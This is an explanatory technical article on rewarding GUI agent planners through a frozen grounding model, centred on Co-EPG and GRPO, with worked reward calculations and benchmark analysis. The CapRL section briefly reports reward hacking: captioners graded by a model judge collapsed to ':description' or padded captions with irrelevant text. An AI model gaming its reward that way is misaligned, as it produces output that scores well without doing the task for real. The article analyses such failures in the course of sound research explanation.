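# Using a trained grounding model to reward an agent's plans

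## Background: agents that plan in words and act in clicks

A graphical user interface (GUI) agent is a program that operates software as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, chooses the agent's actions. Many GUI agents use two such models. A planner reads the task and the screen and writes the next step in words, and a grounding model turns those words into a point on the screen. Since 2025, several research groups have trained planners by passing each written step to a grounding model and rewarding the planner when the resulting click lands in the right place.

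Suppose a user wants used cars within 50 miles of home. The agent has opened a car-search page, which has a field labelled "MILES FROM LOCATION" among the boxes for make, price and mileage. At each step the agent receives the task, a screenshot and the history of its own actions. It must output one action with up to three parts: a type (click, type, select, scroll), a position in pixels, and text if needed. Here the action might be "type", the point (640, 412) and "50". The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the agent gets a new screenshot.

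In a split agent no single model produces all of that. The division that Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-EPG*, use is a common one. Their planner emits the action type, the text, and a plan, which is a short description of the element to act on. Their grounding model receives the plan and the screenshot and returns coordinates. (A plan in this sense covers one next step, not a schedule for the whole task. Some systems replace the grounding model with an executor, a model that turns the plan into the complete action: type, position and text.)

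The field label above comes from one of Zhao and colleagues' examples. A late version of the planner named the field by its on-screen text, "MILES FROM LOCATION", and the click succeeded. They contrast this with a generic plan such as "miles input field". On a car-search page, that phrase could just as well describe a field for the car's mileage.

### Why planning and grounding came apart

The split goes back to early 2024, when *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a web agent called SeeAct. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words. A second stage then had to match the description to an element in the page's HTML. The researchers tried three ways of doing this: searching the HTML for an element with the text and type that GPT-4V had named, giving GPT-4V a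 multiple-choice list of candidates, and drawing numbered boxes over the screenshot and asking GPT-4V for a number.

The best of these methods still trailed human annotators by 20 to 30% at matching the agent's plans to elements on the page. When annotators did the matching, the agent completed 51.1% of its tasks on live websites, compared with 13.3% for a text-only GPT-4 agent. With the numbered boxes, GPT-4V often described the right element but gave the number of a different one. So the agent often planned well enough but failed when it had to click.

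Later that year Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, replaced the matching stage with UGround, a separate model that works from pixels alone. They did this partly to shorten the input. One web page in the SeeAct work took 186,490 tokens (the units a model reads) as HTML, but 1,445 as an image. They also argue for keeping planning and grounding separate. The web has over a billion sites, full of odd icons and local jargon, and they doubt that one model will ever learn all of it. A specialised grounding model is easier to retrain for a new domain, and it works with whichever planner is best at the time. Training a single end-to-end model, by contrast, takes recordings of whole tasks, which are expensive to collect.

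Splitting an agent into a planner and a grounding model helps less than the headline comparisons suggest. Zhao and colleagues report 53.5% of steps correct for their split agent after one round of training and 50.1% for an end-to-end model. But the 53.5% includes a stage of reinforcement learning, and without it the split agent reached 52.6%. In *GTA1*, Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025) paired a grounding model with OpenAI's o3 as planner. Their agent completed 45.2% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test on live desktop software, while OpenAI's own end-to-end agent built on o3 completed 42.9%. The GTA1 agent also drafted eight candidate plans per step and had a model pick the best one, however, and with a single draft it completed 43.4%. These small margins show little more than that a split agent could keep up with an end-to-end one in 2025.

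Separating planning from grounding did change where errors occur. Gou and colleagues sampled 60 failures from each benchmark split they examined and found that bad plans had become the main cause, ahead of bad clicks. Most often the planner accurately described the wrong element. Sometimes it invented an element or wrote a description too vague for even a human to locate the target. A better grounding model can't fix these errors, which is a good reason to train the planner.

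### Training a grounding model

The older way to train a grounding model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate examples. Each example consists of a screenshot, a description of one element, and the coordinates of that element's centre, written as text. Gou and colleagues collected 10 million such elements from 1.3 million screenshots. Most came from web pages, because a page's code gives the exact rectangle around every element. They varied the descriptions, so the same field might appear as "the box labelled MILES FROM LOCATION" (by appearance), "the box to the right of the postcode" (by position) or "set the search radius" (by function). Their model, UGround, found the right element 73.3% of the time on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of 1,272 single instructions, compared with 53.4% for the best earlier model.

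SFT is an awkward fit for this task, however, because it penalises every answer except the exact centre of the field, even though a click anywhere inside the field works. Savarese and colleagues argue for reinforcement learning on these grounds.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model is not shown the right answer. The reward function can be almost anything that returns a number, such as a rule, a program's test result, or another model's verdict. But a single score for the whole output doesn't identify what was wrong with it, and if the model never produces a good output, training has nothing to reinforce.

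Most of the work on GUI agents discussed here uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of research on mathematical reasoning. For one input, the model produces a group of N sampled outputs, and the reward function scores each of them. GRPO then computes an advantage for output i:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of output i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all rewards in the group. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much a single update can change these probabilities.

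Suppose the grounding model gives eight answers for the "MILES FROM LOCATION" field, and three land inside it. With a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each hit gets an advantage of about +1.3 and each miss about −0.8. If only one of the eight lands inside, that hit gets about +2.6, because success was rarer. If all eight hit or all eight miss, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from inputs that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. GRPO also compares each output only with the others in its group, so it reinforces any output that beats the group's average, even when the whole group is poor.

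GTA1 uses this hit-or-miss rule. The reward is 1 if the predicted point lies inside the target box, the labelled rectangle around the correct element, and 0 otherwise. Savarese and colleagues also tried adding a reward for drawing an accurate box around the element and another for writing out reasoning before answering. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark built from professional software, the model trained with the click reward alone scored 50.1%, while those trained with added rewards scored between 42.2% and 46.9%. On two easier benchmarks, the click reward alone came first on one and a close second on the other.

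Such a rule depends on accurate boxes, but some labelled boxes in the training data didn't line up with what was on the screen because of animations or slow rendering. Savarese and colleagues ran a separate element detector over each screenshot and removed examples where no detected element overlapped the label well enough.

The 0/1 rule also treats a click one pixel outside the field the same as a click on the other side of the page. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replace it with a reward that falls off smoothly with distance. Their model predicts a box, and the main term of the reward depends on how far the centre of that box lies from the true centre:

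reward = exp(−½ [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²])

Here dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances, and σx and σy are half the element's width and height, so the same error lowers the reward less for a bigger element. A second term scores the overlap between the two boxes. For a field 200 pixels wide and 40 high, a prediction at the centre scores 1 and one on the right-hand edge about 0.61. A prediction ten pixels below the field still scores about 0.32, whereas the 0/1 rule gives it 0.

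In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the smooth reward reached 93.3% on ScreenSpot-v2, compared with 87.4% for a 0/1 reward. When they kept the smooth formula but gave the reward only for clicks inside the box, accuracy fell to 88.4%, so most of the gain seems to come from credit for near misses. Yet GTA1's model of the same size reached 92.4% on that benchmark with a 0/1 reward, and scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 47.5% for the smooth version. The two teams used different base models and data, so this doesn't settle which reward is better, but it suggests that partial credit is helpful but not necessary.

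### A rule-based reward for whole actions

The same approach extends from clicks to complete actions, provided one model emits the whole action itself. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, train such a model with GRPO and score each output against the reference action, the one on record as correct for that screen and task. The score adds three parts:

- 1 if the action type matches the reference
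- 1 if the click point lies inside the target box
- 1 if the text matches the reference text with an F1 score above 0.5

F1 measures overlap by combining the share of the output's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. Outputs in the required format earn an additional reward, which has its own weight.

On the car-search page, an agent that clicks the price box by mistake still earns the point for choosing "click". The text rule can also reward errors. If the reference is "within 50 miles" and the agent types "within 25 miles", two of the three words match, so the word-by-word F1 is 0.67 and the agent gets the full point for the wrong radius.

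Even so, training with the rule produced a decent agent from very little data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 examples reached 80.1% on ScreenSpot, compared with 63.6% after SFT on the same examples. Luo and colleagues ran nine passes over the data for reinforcement learning and only one for SFT, so some of that gap may come from extra training. They also selected the examples to suit GRPO, by having an existing model attempt each candidate ten times and dropping those it always or never solved.

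Each of this reward's three parts requires a recorded answer, which is a type, a box or a string. The sentence that a planner writes for a grounding model has no recorded answer, and it contains no coordinates to check against the box.

### Two benchmarks of recorded steps

Most of the scores for split agents come from two benchmarks. Multimodal-Mind2Web has about 2,000 web tasks, each with a written instruction, the sequence of actions a human annotator took, and a screenshot from before each action. Its 1,013 test tasks fall into three groups: new tasks on familiar websites, new websites, and new domains.

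AndroidControl does the same for phones, with about 15,000 tasks that people demonstrated across 833 apps. In its high-level setting, the agent is given only the overall goal. In its low-level setting, it is also given a human-written instruction for the current step, such as "set the hours to 6".

The main metric on both is the step success rate, the share of steps in which action type, position and text are all correct. On AndroidControl it is usually called step accuracy. Papers that use Multimodal-Mind2Web also report element accuracy, which measures whether the agent picked the right element, and operation F1, which measures how well the action type and text match the reference. Gou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both test on 500 randomly chosen AndroidControl steps. At an accuracy of 75%, a sample of that size has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a one-point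 lead means little.

Both benchmarks test single recorded steps, not live tasks. The agent sees a stored screenshot and proposes an action, which is scored on whether it matches the recorded one. The action is never carried out, so the next screenshot also comes from the recording. If the annotator filled in the search radius before the price, an agent that starts with the price fails the step, even though either order would work on a real website. Zheng and colleagues found a clear discrepancy between recorded and live results for this reason and regard live testing as the better guide.

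With people doing the grounding, SeeAct matched the annotator's recorded action on 62 to 65% of steps. A typical task takes about seven steps, so if each step succeeded independently at that rate, the agent would finish about 4% of tasks. On live websites it finished 51.1%. The calculation is crude, because errors cluster in hard tasks and a live agent can recover from a bad click. But the gap is so wide that many of the "wrong" steps were probably reasonable moves that the annotator happened not to make.

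## Why a plan cannot be checked against a reference answer

The obvious fix for a missing answer is to write one. An annotator could look at the car-search page and write "the box to the right of the postcode", and a program could score the planner by how closely its own sentence resembles the annotator's. Two groups that train planners rule out scoring the sentence directly. Zhao and colleagues hold that a plan's quality "cannot be directly evaluated", because it depends on whether the grounding model can use the plan to locate the target. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Training High-Level Schedulers with Execution-Feedback Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon GUI Automation*, train a planner that they call a coordinator, and they object that judging its instructions directly "lacks an objective standard". The argument behind these remarks goes roughly like this:

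1. Many different sentences pick out the same element on a screen.
2. A plan is good if the model that reads it finds the right element.
3. So resemblance to a reference sentence is the wrong thing to measure.

Two correct descriptions can have almost no words in common. If the reference is "the box labelled MILES FROM LOCATION", then "Search radius field next to the postcode" describes the same box but shares only the word "the", giving a word-overlap F1 of 0.15. A wrong description can also match the reference closely. If the reference is "the box to the right of the postcode" and the planner writes "the box to the left of the postcode", seven of the eight words match and the F1 is 0.88, but the click lands in the wrong box. With the cut-off of 0.5 that GUI-R1 uses for typed text, the correct plan would get no reward and the wrong one would get full reward.

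A similarity score based on meaning would help a little, because it could rate "search radius" and "miles from location" as similar. But comparing two sentences cannot establish that the box labelled MILES FROM LOCATION is also the box to the right of the postcode, because neither sentence contains that fact. Establishing it requires finding the element in the screenshot, which is what the grounding model does. Whether a description is specific enough also depends on the screen, because "miles input field" is ambiguous only when the page also has a mileage box.

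Collecting more reference sentences doesn't solve this either. In *A Joint Speaker-Listener-Reinforcer Model for Referring Expressions*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2016) trained models to write referring expressions, phrases that pick out one object in a photograph, such as "the man in the blue shirt". They gathered about ten human-written expressions per object for two of their datasets and scored their models with METEOR, a standard measure of overlap with references. They also asked people to read the models' expressions and click on the object. On one set of photographs, an older system scored higher than their full model on METEOR (0.283 to 0.268), but people clicked on the right object more often with the full model (74.1% to 71.4%). Of five systems tested on another set, the one with the highest METEOR score came fourth in correct clicks. The two measures did agree on the best system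 overall, a version of the full model with an added reranking step. Overlap with references is therefore somewhat informative, but it doesn't reliably distinguish between decent systems.

The second premise needs a qualification, because grounding models differ. In the car-search example of Zhao and colleagues, after two rounds of training the planner identified the right field and value, but the grounding model still clicked in the wrong place. They attribute this to a mismatch between the two models. If an agent will run with one particular grounding model, it makes sense to train the planner to write for that model. But the reward then measures how well the two models fit together, which is not quite the same as how good the description is.

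### The step instructions in AndroidControl

AndroidControl contains a reference sentence for each step, so it looks like a counterexample. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, built the dataset by having 20 annotators operate real phones. Before each action, the annotator typed a short description of it, as if telling someone else what to do. Most descriptions are 3 to 14 words long, and Li and colleagues left the typos in. The training set alone has almost 75,000 steps, each with a description that a planner's output could be compared with.

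Scoring a plan by its word overlap with an annotator's instruction can penalize a useful plan and reward a wrong one. One annotator wrote "add a new alarm". If that requires tapping a plus icon, a planner that writes "tap the plus icon at the bottom" gives the grounding model a more useful description but shares no words with the reference. Another annotator wrote "set the hours to 6". A planner that writes "set the minutes to 6" gets an F1 of 0.8. Training on this score would mostly make the planner write like these 20 annotators, who often stated the purpose of a step without describing any element.

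The annotators' sentences don't reliably lead a model to the right action, either. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the whole training set and gave it the overall goal, the annotator's sentence for each step and a text description of the screen. On tasks like those in training, it got 83.2% of steps right. Some of the errors surely come from the model rather than the sentences. Still, a planner that reproduced every annotator's sentence word for word would get a perfect similarity score, and this model would get about one step in six wrong when following it.

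Zhao and colleagues use the sentences as input. In the low-level setting, their planner reads the human instruction and has to turn it into a description of an element. Before reinforcement learning starts, they also train the planner to imitate plans written by models, keeping only those from which a grounding model found the target. A plan that passes this test is a useful training example, though it would be a poor standard for grading other plans.

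### Where the correct click comes from

A program can check the grounding model's click against a reference, but training datasets differ in what reference they provide.

Recordings of people provide an action type, any text, and a target box for each step. Zhao and colleagues work with such recordings, so only the plan lacks a reference answer. They use the grounding model to check the plan, and any wording that leads to a click inside the box counts as correct.

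The recorded target matters as much as the grounding model, because a plan can clearly describe the wrong element. If the planner should have chosen the search radius but its plan is "the price box", the grounding model will click the price box, and the error can be detected only by comparing that click with the recorded target.

Recordings of people are expensive, so some systems, such as CODA, another split agent, take their reference actions from a model. The reward calculation can stay the same, but the reward now measures agreement with another model and is only as good as that model's actions. If that model clicked the price box by mistake, a plan for the radius box gets a reward of 0 and a plan for the price box gets a reward of 1. Checking an action may well be easier than checking a sentence, for instance by seeing whether the task succeeded, but someone or something still has to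 do it.

When an agent works on a live website from only the user's request, there may be no reference action. The grounding model still returns a point for every plan, but nobody knows whether it's the right one. The model's confidence might indicate how clear the plan's description is, but a clearly described step can still be useless. The reward has to come from another source, such as whether the task eventually succeeds or a judge's opinion.

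So the grounding model solves the problem when a trustworthy target exists. Otherwise it moves the problem from the sentence to the action.

### One labelled action per screen

A reward based on recorded steps has the same weakness as the benchmarks. It counts a good alternative as wrong because it accepts only the way that the annotator picked. Yet in their AndroidControl prompt, Zhao and colleagues tell the planner that "there will be multiple ways to complete a task, pick the easiest one."

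Suppose again that the annotator filled in the search radius before the price. The planner writes eight plans for the same screen, five for the radius box and three for the price box, and the grounding model clicks the correct box for each. The radius plans get a reward of 1 and the price plans get 0. Under GRPO, each radius plan then has an advantage of about +0.8 and each price plan about −1.3, so training makes the price plans less likely even though filling in the price is a good next step. If all eight plans had named the price box, every reward would have been 0 and the planner would have learned nothing from the screen.

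Li and colleagues count some equivalent actions as correct in their tests, but this helps only when a rule can identify the equivalence. They also told annotators to avoid unnecessary actions, so a planner trained on the recordings probably gets little practice at recovering from its own errors.

The recorded route is usually valid, so a planner that learns to follow it can still finish the task. But where the annotator's choice was arbitrary, rewarding the planner for matching it mostly wastes training signal. This may be common, since many of SeeAct's "wrong" steps on recorded pages seem to have been reasonable. A reference sentence would have the same limit because it also describes only one possible step, and it would penalise good plans that are worded differently.

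### Descriptions that a listener can use

Scoring a description by whether a listener finds the object is older than GUI agents. Researchers studying referring expressions did this about a decade ago, with much smaller neural networks. Their data also came from a game with this rule. For RefCOCO, a set of expressions for 50,000 objects in photographs, one player described an object and another had to click on it. Both scored points if the click landed inside the object.

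Luo and Shakhnarovich (2017), in *Comprehension-guided referring expressions*, replaced the second player with a model. They trained a comprehension model on human-written expressions to choose the described object from the candidates in a photograph, and then froze it. One of their methods adds the comprehension model's error to the loss of the model that writes the expressions:

L = L_gen + λ L_com

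L_gen is the usual penalty for departing from the human expression, which keeps the language fluent. L_com is high when the comprehension model gives the right object a low probability, and λ balances the two. GRPO needs only a score, but here the training signal has to pass backwards through the comprehension model into the writer. Choosing a definite word blocks that signal, so Luo and Shakhnarovich gave the comprehension model the writer's probabilities for each word instead. Their other method does not change the writer's training. The writer produces 100 candidate expressions, and the method selects one using a score that combines fluency with the comprehension model's output.

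On RefCOCO photographs of people, the comprehension model found the right object for 97% of the selected expressions. Human readers did so for 66%, but their test was stricter because two people both had to click correctly. If their errors were independent, each person was right about 81% of the time, still well below 97%. The same model was right for only about 74% of the expressions that people had written. Much of the 97% therefore seems to come from picking, out of 100 candidates, a phrase that happened to suit this one model.

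People did benefit from the selection. With the baseline system's expressions, they had found the object only 53% of the time. Training against the comprehension model was less dependable. One such variant raised human success on three of four test sets but lowered it from 35% to 25% on the fourth, where the comprehension model's accuracy hardly changed. Each human test used only 100 images, so that drop could partly be chance. Luo and Shakhnarovich kept human-written expressions in the training throughout because they expected a writer guided by the comprehension model alone to produce expressions that people couldn't understand.

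Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the same purpose. Their system has a speaker that writes expressions, a listener that matches expressions to objects, and a "reinforcer" that supplies the reward. The reinforcer scores how well an object and an expression match, from 0 to 1. They trained it on paired objects and expressions, then held it fixed. The speaker's reward was therefore a learned estimate of fit, whereas a planner's reward depends on an actual click. Adding the reinforcer alone raised human success by 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points across four test sets. Adding both the reinforcer and the listener raised it by about 1 to 5 points. However, according to *Generating Easy-to-Understand Referring Expressions for Target Identifications* (2018), a model that is better at comprehension does not always generate better sentences.

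In all of this work, the model received the target object as input and only had to describe it. A planner also has to choose which element to act on, so these results apply only to how well it words its plans.

### Captions that answer questions

A click can't test a caption for a whole image, because the caption has no single target object. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses questions instead. A vision-language model writes several captions for an image, and a text-only language model, which never sees the image, answers multiple-choice questions from each caption. If a question is about the colour of a frisbee, the caption has to mention that colour. The caption's reward is the share of correct answers, and GRPO trains the vision-language model on this reward. Xing and colleagues avoid reference captions for much the same reasons that apply to plans: many different captions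 are accurate, and a model that imitates one caption per image tends to memorise it.

A 72-billion-parameter vision-language model wrote the questions and the answer key, much as a model can supply an agent's reference actions. A 3-billion-parameter model then attempted each question, and Xing and colleagues kept only the questions it answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This filter removes questions that general knowledge can answer, and presumably many faulty ones, but it does not catch errors that both models make.

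Training raised a 3-billion-parameter captioner's average score on eleven benchmarks from 39.9 to 48.3, matching a 72-billion-parameter model that had not had this training. That test closely resembles the reward, though, because a fine-tuned version of the same text-only model answers questions from the captions. For a more independent and convincing test, Xing and colleagues replaced the captions in two existing datasets with their own and trained other vision-language models on the results. Average scores on twelve benchmarks rose by less, from 56.7 to 58.7 with one dataset and from 57.1 to 59.9 with the other.

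They also tried asking a vision-language model to grade the captions directly. With one judge, the average fell to 38.4, and the captions shrank until the captioner wrote only ":description". With another, the average reached 42.5, and the captioner learned to pad its captions with irrelevant text. Both judges were 3-billion-parameter models, so these results don't show that a stronger judge would fail the same way.

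A grounding model sees the whole screen, so it can sometimes click the right field even when the plan describes it badly. The text-only reader avoids this problem because it can't see the image and can only answer correctly by using the caption or guessing.

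## How a grounding model turns a plan into a reward

Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud and the University of Tokyo built Co-EPG, a system that rewards a planner when a grounding model can follow its plan to the right place on the screen. It came out in November 2025, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. The reward is simple enough to calculate by hand.

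### From a plan to a score

On web pages, Co-EPG's planner gets a list of 50 likely target elements, picked by a smaller model, in addition to the task, the screenshot and its own earlier actions. The web prompt requires three sentences of reasoning, followed by the plan, the action type (click, type or select) and a value. The value is the text to type or the option to select, or "None" for a click. The phone prompt has a longer list of actions and limits the plan to one sentence of at most 30 words.

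The grounding model sees only the screenshot and the plan, not the task, the history, the planner's reasoning or the list of elements. A plan such as "the field the user needs next" is therefore useless to it, however well the planner understood the task. In symbols:

(plan, type, value) = planner(task, screen, history)

point = grounding model(screenshot, plan)

Three checks compare this output with the recorded action:

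r_plan = 1 if the point lies inside the target box, otherwise 0

r_type = 1 if the type equals the recorded type, otherwise 0

r_value = 1 if the F1 score between the value and the recorded value is above 0.5, otherwise 0

The final reward is:

r = 0 if r_type = 0 or r_value = 0; otherwise r = r_plan

With a single grounding model, the reward is the product of the three checks, so the planner earns 1 when all three pass and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues took the type and value checks from GUI-R1 but dropped its partial credit, so the right action type earns nothing if the click lands in the wrong box.

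The value check is as loose as in GUI-R1. "25 miles" narrowly fails against "50 miles", because one matching word out of two gives an F1 of exactly 0.5 and the rule requires more than 0.5.

The formulas also assume that every action has a target box. Scrolling and opening an app have none, and for those actions the phone prompt instructs the planner to write "None" as its plan. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they set r_plan for these actions. Presumably the planner gets full reward if the type and value match.

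### One group of seven plans

For each recorded step, the planner writes seven outputs, with some randomness so that they differ. Suppose the recorded action is to type "50" into the field labelled "MILES FROM LOCATION", and the planner produces this group:

| Plan | Type | Value | Where the click lands | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the MILES FROM LOCATION field | type | 50 | radius field | 1 | +0.87 |
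| the box to the right of the postcode | type | 50 | radius field | 1 | +0.87 |
| please use the search radius box | type | 50 | radius field | 1 | +0.87 |
| miles input field | type | 50 | radius field | 1 | +0.87 |
| the box for miles | type | 50 | mileage field | 0 | −1.15 |
| the MILES FROM LOCATION field | type | 25 | radius field | 0 | −1.15 |
| the MILES FROM LOCATION field | click | None | radius field | 0 | −1.15 |

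Four of the seven rewards are 1, so the mean is 4/7, or 0.571. The standard deviation is √(0.571 × 0.429), or 0.495. Each hit therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.571)/0.495 = +0.87, and each miss has (0 − 0.571)/0.495 = −1.15. (This calculation divides by seven when averaging the squared differences. Dividing by six, which some software does, gives +0.80 and −1.07. Zhao and colleagues don't specify which they use, and it affects only the size of the update.)

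The last two plans are good, but they get an advantage of −1.15 because the planner chose the wrong value or the wrong type, and GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole output. The phrase "the MILES FROM LOCATION field" appears once with +0.87 and twice with −1.15, so this group probably makes the best plan on the list less likely. The vague "miles input field" becomes more likely because it happened to work. A lot of the signal from any one group is therefore noise, but over thousands of groups such accidents should mostly cancel out, as long as errors in the value are unrelated to how the planner describes the element.

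The planner learns nothing from a group of seven hits or seven misses, as with the eight clicks in the earlier example. Every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is 0, so the formula as printed divides zero by zero. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the denominator, as *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does in its version, so every advantage is 0.

Groups in which all seven outputs get the same reward become more common as the planner improves. If each output succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of such a group is p⁷ + (1 − p)⁷. This is under 2% when p is 0.5, 48% when p is 0.9, and 93% when p is 0.99.

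Still, many steps do seem to have mixed results. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, drew eight samples per step from GUI-R1's 3-billion-parameter model. At least one sample was correct on far more steps than the model's default answer was. That model is not a split agent, but the same is likely true of planners. If so, GRPO can shift probability towards good actions that the planner already sometimes produces.

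The update itself maximises the average, over the outputs in a group, of:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 0.8, 1.2) A_i) − 0.01 × KL

A_i is the advantage of output i. The ratio ρ_i is the output's probability under the updated planner divided by its probability under the planner that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good output has become 20% more likely, or a bad output 20% less likely, changing its probability further in that direction does not improve the objective in that update.

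The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the planner's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, usually the planner before reinforcement learning. A coefficient of 0.01 makes this a mild penalty. Many recent projects drop the term entirely. Yang and colleagues argue that GUI agents need it because the reward counts good alternatives to the recorded action as failures, and the penalty limits how much those errors can change the model.

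### What the reward leaves out

The reward depends only on the point, the type and the value, so the three sentences of reasoning go unchecked. A planner could misread the request as one to sell a car and still name the right field. GRPO would then reinforce the mistaken reasoning along with the plan, because both belong to the same output.

A plan's wording affects the reward only if it changes where the grounding model clicks. "Please use the search radius box" earns the same reward as the bare label, and politeness, brevity and good grammar don't raise it. A false detail doesn't lower the reward if the model still clicks the right field, so "The blue MILES FROM LOCATION field" can earn 1 even if the field is grey.

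The reward covers one recorded screen at a time, so later steps don't count. A step gets no extra reward for making the rest of the task easier, and the reward doesn't depend on whether the user ends up with a list of cars within 50 miles.

All mistakes also get the same reward. The planner gets 0 whether it picks an empty patch of the page or wrongly picks a button that submits a payment. This is harmless when training on recordings, because nobody executes the click, but it gives the planner no training signal to be more careful with actions that are hard to undo.

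The designers clearly wanted the reward to ignore the plan's wording. Its failure to check the plan's reasoning is more worrying, because a planner that reaches the right field for a bad reason is less likely to find the right one on an unfamiliar page.

### The loop around GRPO

Before reinforcement learning with GRPO, the planner learns to imitate plans written by other models. Zhao and colleagues had several openly available vision-language models write a plan for each recorded step. The prompt included the correct type, value and target box, so the models only had to describe the right element, not identify it. A second set of models then tried to locate the target from each plan, and the team kept the plans that passed this check.

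Each round of training then has three stages:

1. SFT trains the planner to produce the plans that passed, with their types and values, and trains the grounding model to turn those plans into coordinates.
2. GRPO trains the planner further. The grounding model stays frozen and supplies the reward.
3. The new planner joins the models that write plans, and the new grounding model joins the models that check them. Together they produce the dataset for the next round.

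Zhao and colleagues ran three rounds and kept only the two most recent versions of their own models in the pools.

The grounding model is trained only by SFT on each new batch of plans, not by reinforcement learning, so it learns the planner's new phrasing one round late. In the first round, for example, GRPO changes how the planner describes fields, but the agent runs with a grounding model trained on other models' plans. The second round's data then includes some of the new phrasing.

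Over the rounds, the share of plans that the grounding models could follow rose by 8.84%, and the number of different plans per task rose by nearly four. More variety should help the grounding model. The rising share is harder to interpret, because the models being trained also do some of the checking.

Zhao and colleagues trained planners with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both based on Qwen2.5-VL, a family of vision-language models from Alibaba. Their web data contains 6,862 labelled steps. GRPO makes three passes over the data with seven outputs per step, so if it uses every step, a grounding model makes about 144,000 clicks per run. Paying human annotators to do this would be too expensive. A run takes about 48 hours on seven A100 GPUs, or 336 GPU-hours.

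So the method replaces much of the annotation with computation. Co-EPG used 6,862 labelled steps, while AGUVIS-7B, the strongest earlier web agent in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, used 283,500, about 40 times as many. That ratio slightly overstates the saving, because Co-EPG's count leaves out the work of the larger models that wrote and checked plans for those steps.

### What GRPO added and what new data added

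Zhao and colleagues report two scores for each of the three rounds, one after SFT alone and one after GRPO. Each pair in the table lists them in that order, in per cent. The web scores are step success rates averaged over the three test groups of Multimodal-Mind2Web, and the phone scores are averaged over the high-level and low-level settings of AndroidControl.

| Planner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
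|---|---|---|---|
| Web, 7B | 52.6 → 53.5 | 54.5 → 55.0 | 56.5 → 58.4 |
| Web, 3B | 44.9 → 46.6 | 47.2 → 48.8 | 49.0 → 51.4 |
| Phone, 7B | 77.9 → 79.0 | 79.7 → 80.9 | 82.0 → 83.1 |
| Phone, 3B | 74.4 → 75.8 | 77.0 → 79.0 | 80.5 → 81.8 |

GRPO raised the score in all twelve cases, by between 0.5 and 2.4 points and by 1.4 on average. The repeated data rounds raised scores more. Between the first round and the third, scores after SFT alone rose by 3.9 points for the 7B web planner, 4.1 for both the 3B web planner and the 7B phone planner, and 6.1 for the 3B phone planner. After SFT on fresh data, every agent also scored higher than it had after GRPO in the previous round. The 7B web agent, for instance, scored 53.5% at the end of round 1 and 54.5% after SFT in round 2.

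The whole procedure raised that agent's score by 5.8 points, from 52.6% to 58.4%. The last GRPO stage added 1.9 of those points, and the other 3.9 came from earlier in the procedure. For the 7B phone agent, the last GRPO stage added 1.1 points and the earlier training added 4.1.

The 3.9 points may not come from data alone, however. The planner trained with GRPO helps write the next dataset, so some of GRPO's benefit may show up a round later as a better SFT score. Zhao and colleagues describe the SFT scores in one place as the result of removing GRPO and in another as the result before GRPO is applied. If they ran a separate loop that never used GRPO, the data rounds account for all 3.9 points. If they scored the planner midway through each round of a loop that did use GRPO, which seems the more natural reading of their results, GRPO accounts for part of the gain. The grounding model also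 improves between rounds, so some of the increase may come from more accurate clicks rather than better plans.

Comparisons within a round are cleaner because only the planner changes while the grounding model stays the same, but even here not all of the gains come from better descriptions. When GRPO trained the 7B web planner in round 3, element accuracy rose by 1.5 points on average and operation F1 by 1.8. The rise in operation F1 shows that the planner got better at choosing action types and values, which a simple rule can reward without a grounding model. Zhao and colleagues don't report a run that trained with GRPO on only the type and value checks, so it's unknown how much of the 1.9-point gain those checks would have produced on their own.

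The choice of grader also matters. All the GRPO scores in the table come from training with a weighted panel of three grounding models as the grader. With the simplest reward, which uses only Co-EPG's own grounding model, the final web average was 56.5%, the same as after SFT.

On phones, GRPO helped most in the high-level setting, where planning is hardest. It raised the 3B planner's high-level accuracy by 2.6, 3.8 and 2.4 points in the three rounds. In the low-level setting, where the planner can read a human instruction for the step, it added 0.2 points each round. Low-level scores were already close to 90%, which left less room for improvement. The 7B planner shows the same pattern in rounds 2 and 3, but in round 1 its high-level score fell from 67.0% to 66.8% and its low-level score rose by 2.4 points.

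### How much of this could be noise

Zhao and colleagues state that every result is the average of three independent runs, but they give no standard deviations, ranges or individual scores. A reader can't tell whether the runs differed by a tenth of a point or by two points.

The AndroidControl scores look odd for averages of three runs. The test uses 500 steps, so each step is worth 0.2 points, and all 24 of the separate high-level and low-level scores are multiples of 0.2. A single run always gives a multiple of 0.2, but the average of three differing runs would do so only about a third of the time. Perhaps the team tested one trained model three times without random sampling and got identical answers, or perhaps these are single runs. Either way, the scores don't show how much retraining the planner from scratch would change the result. The 7B planner's high-level gain in round 3, from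 72.0% to 74.2%, is 11 steps out of 500.

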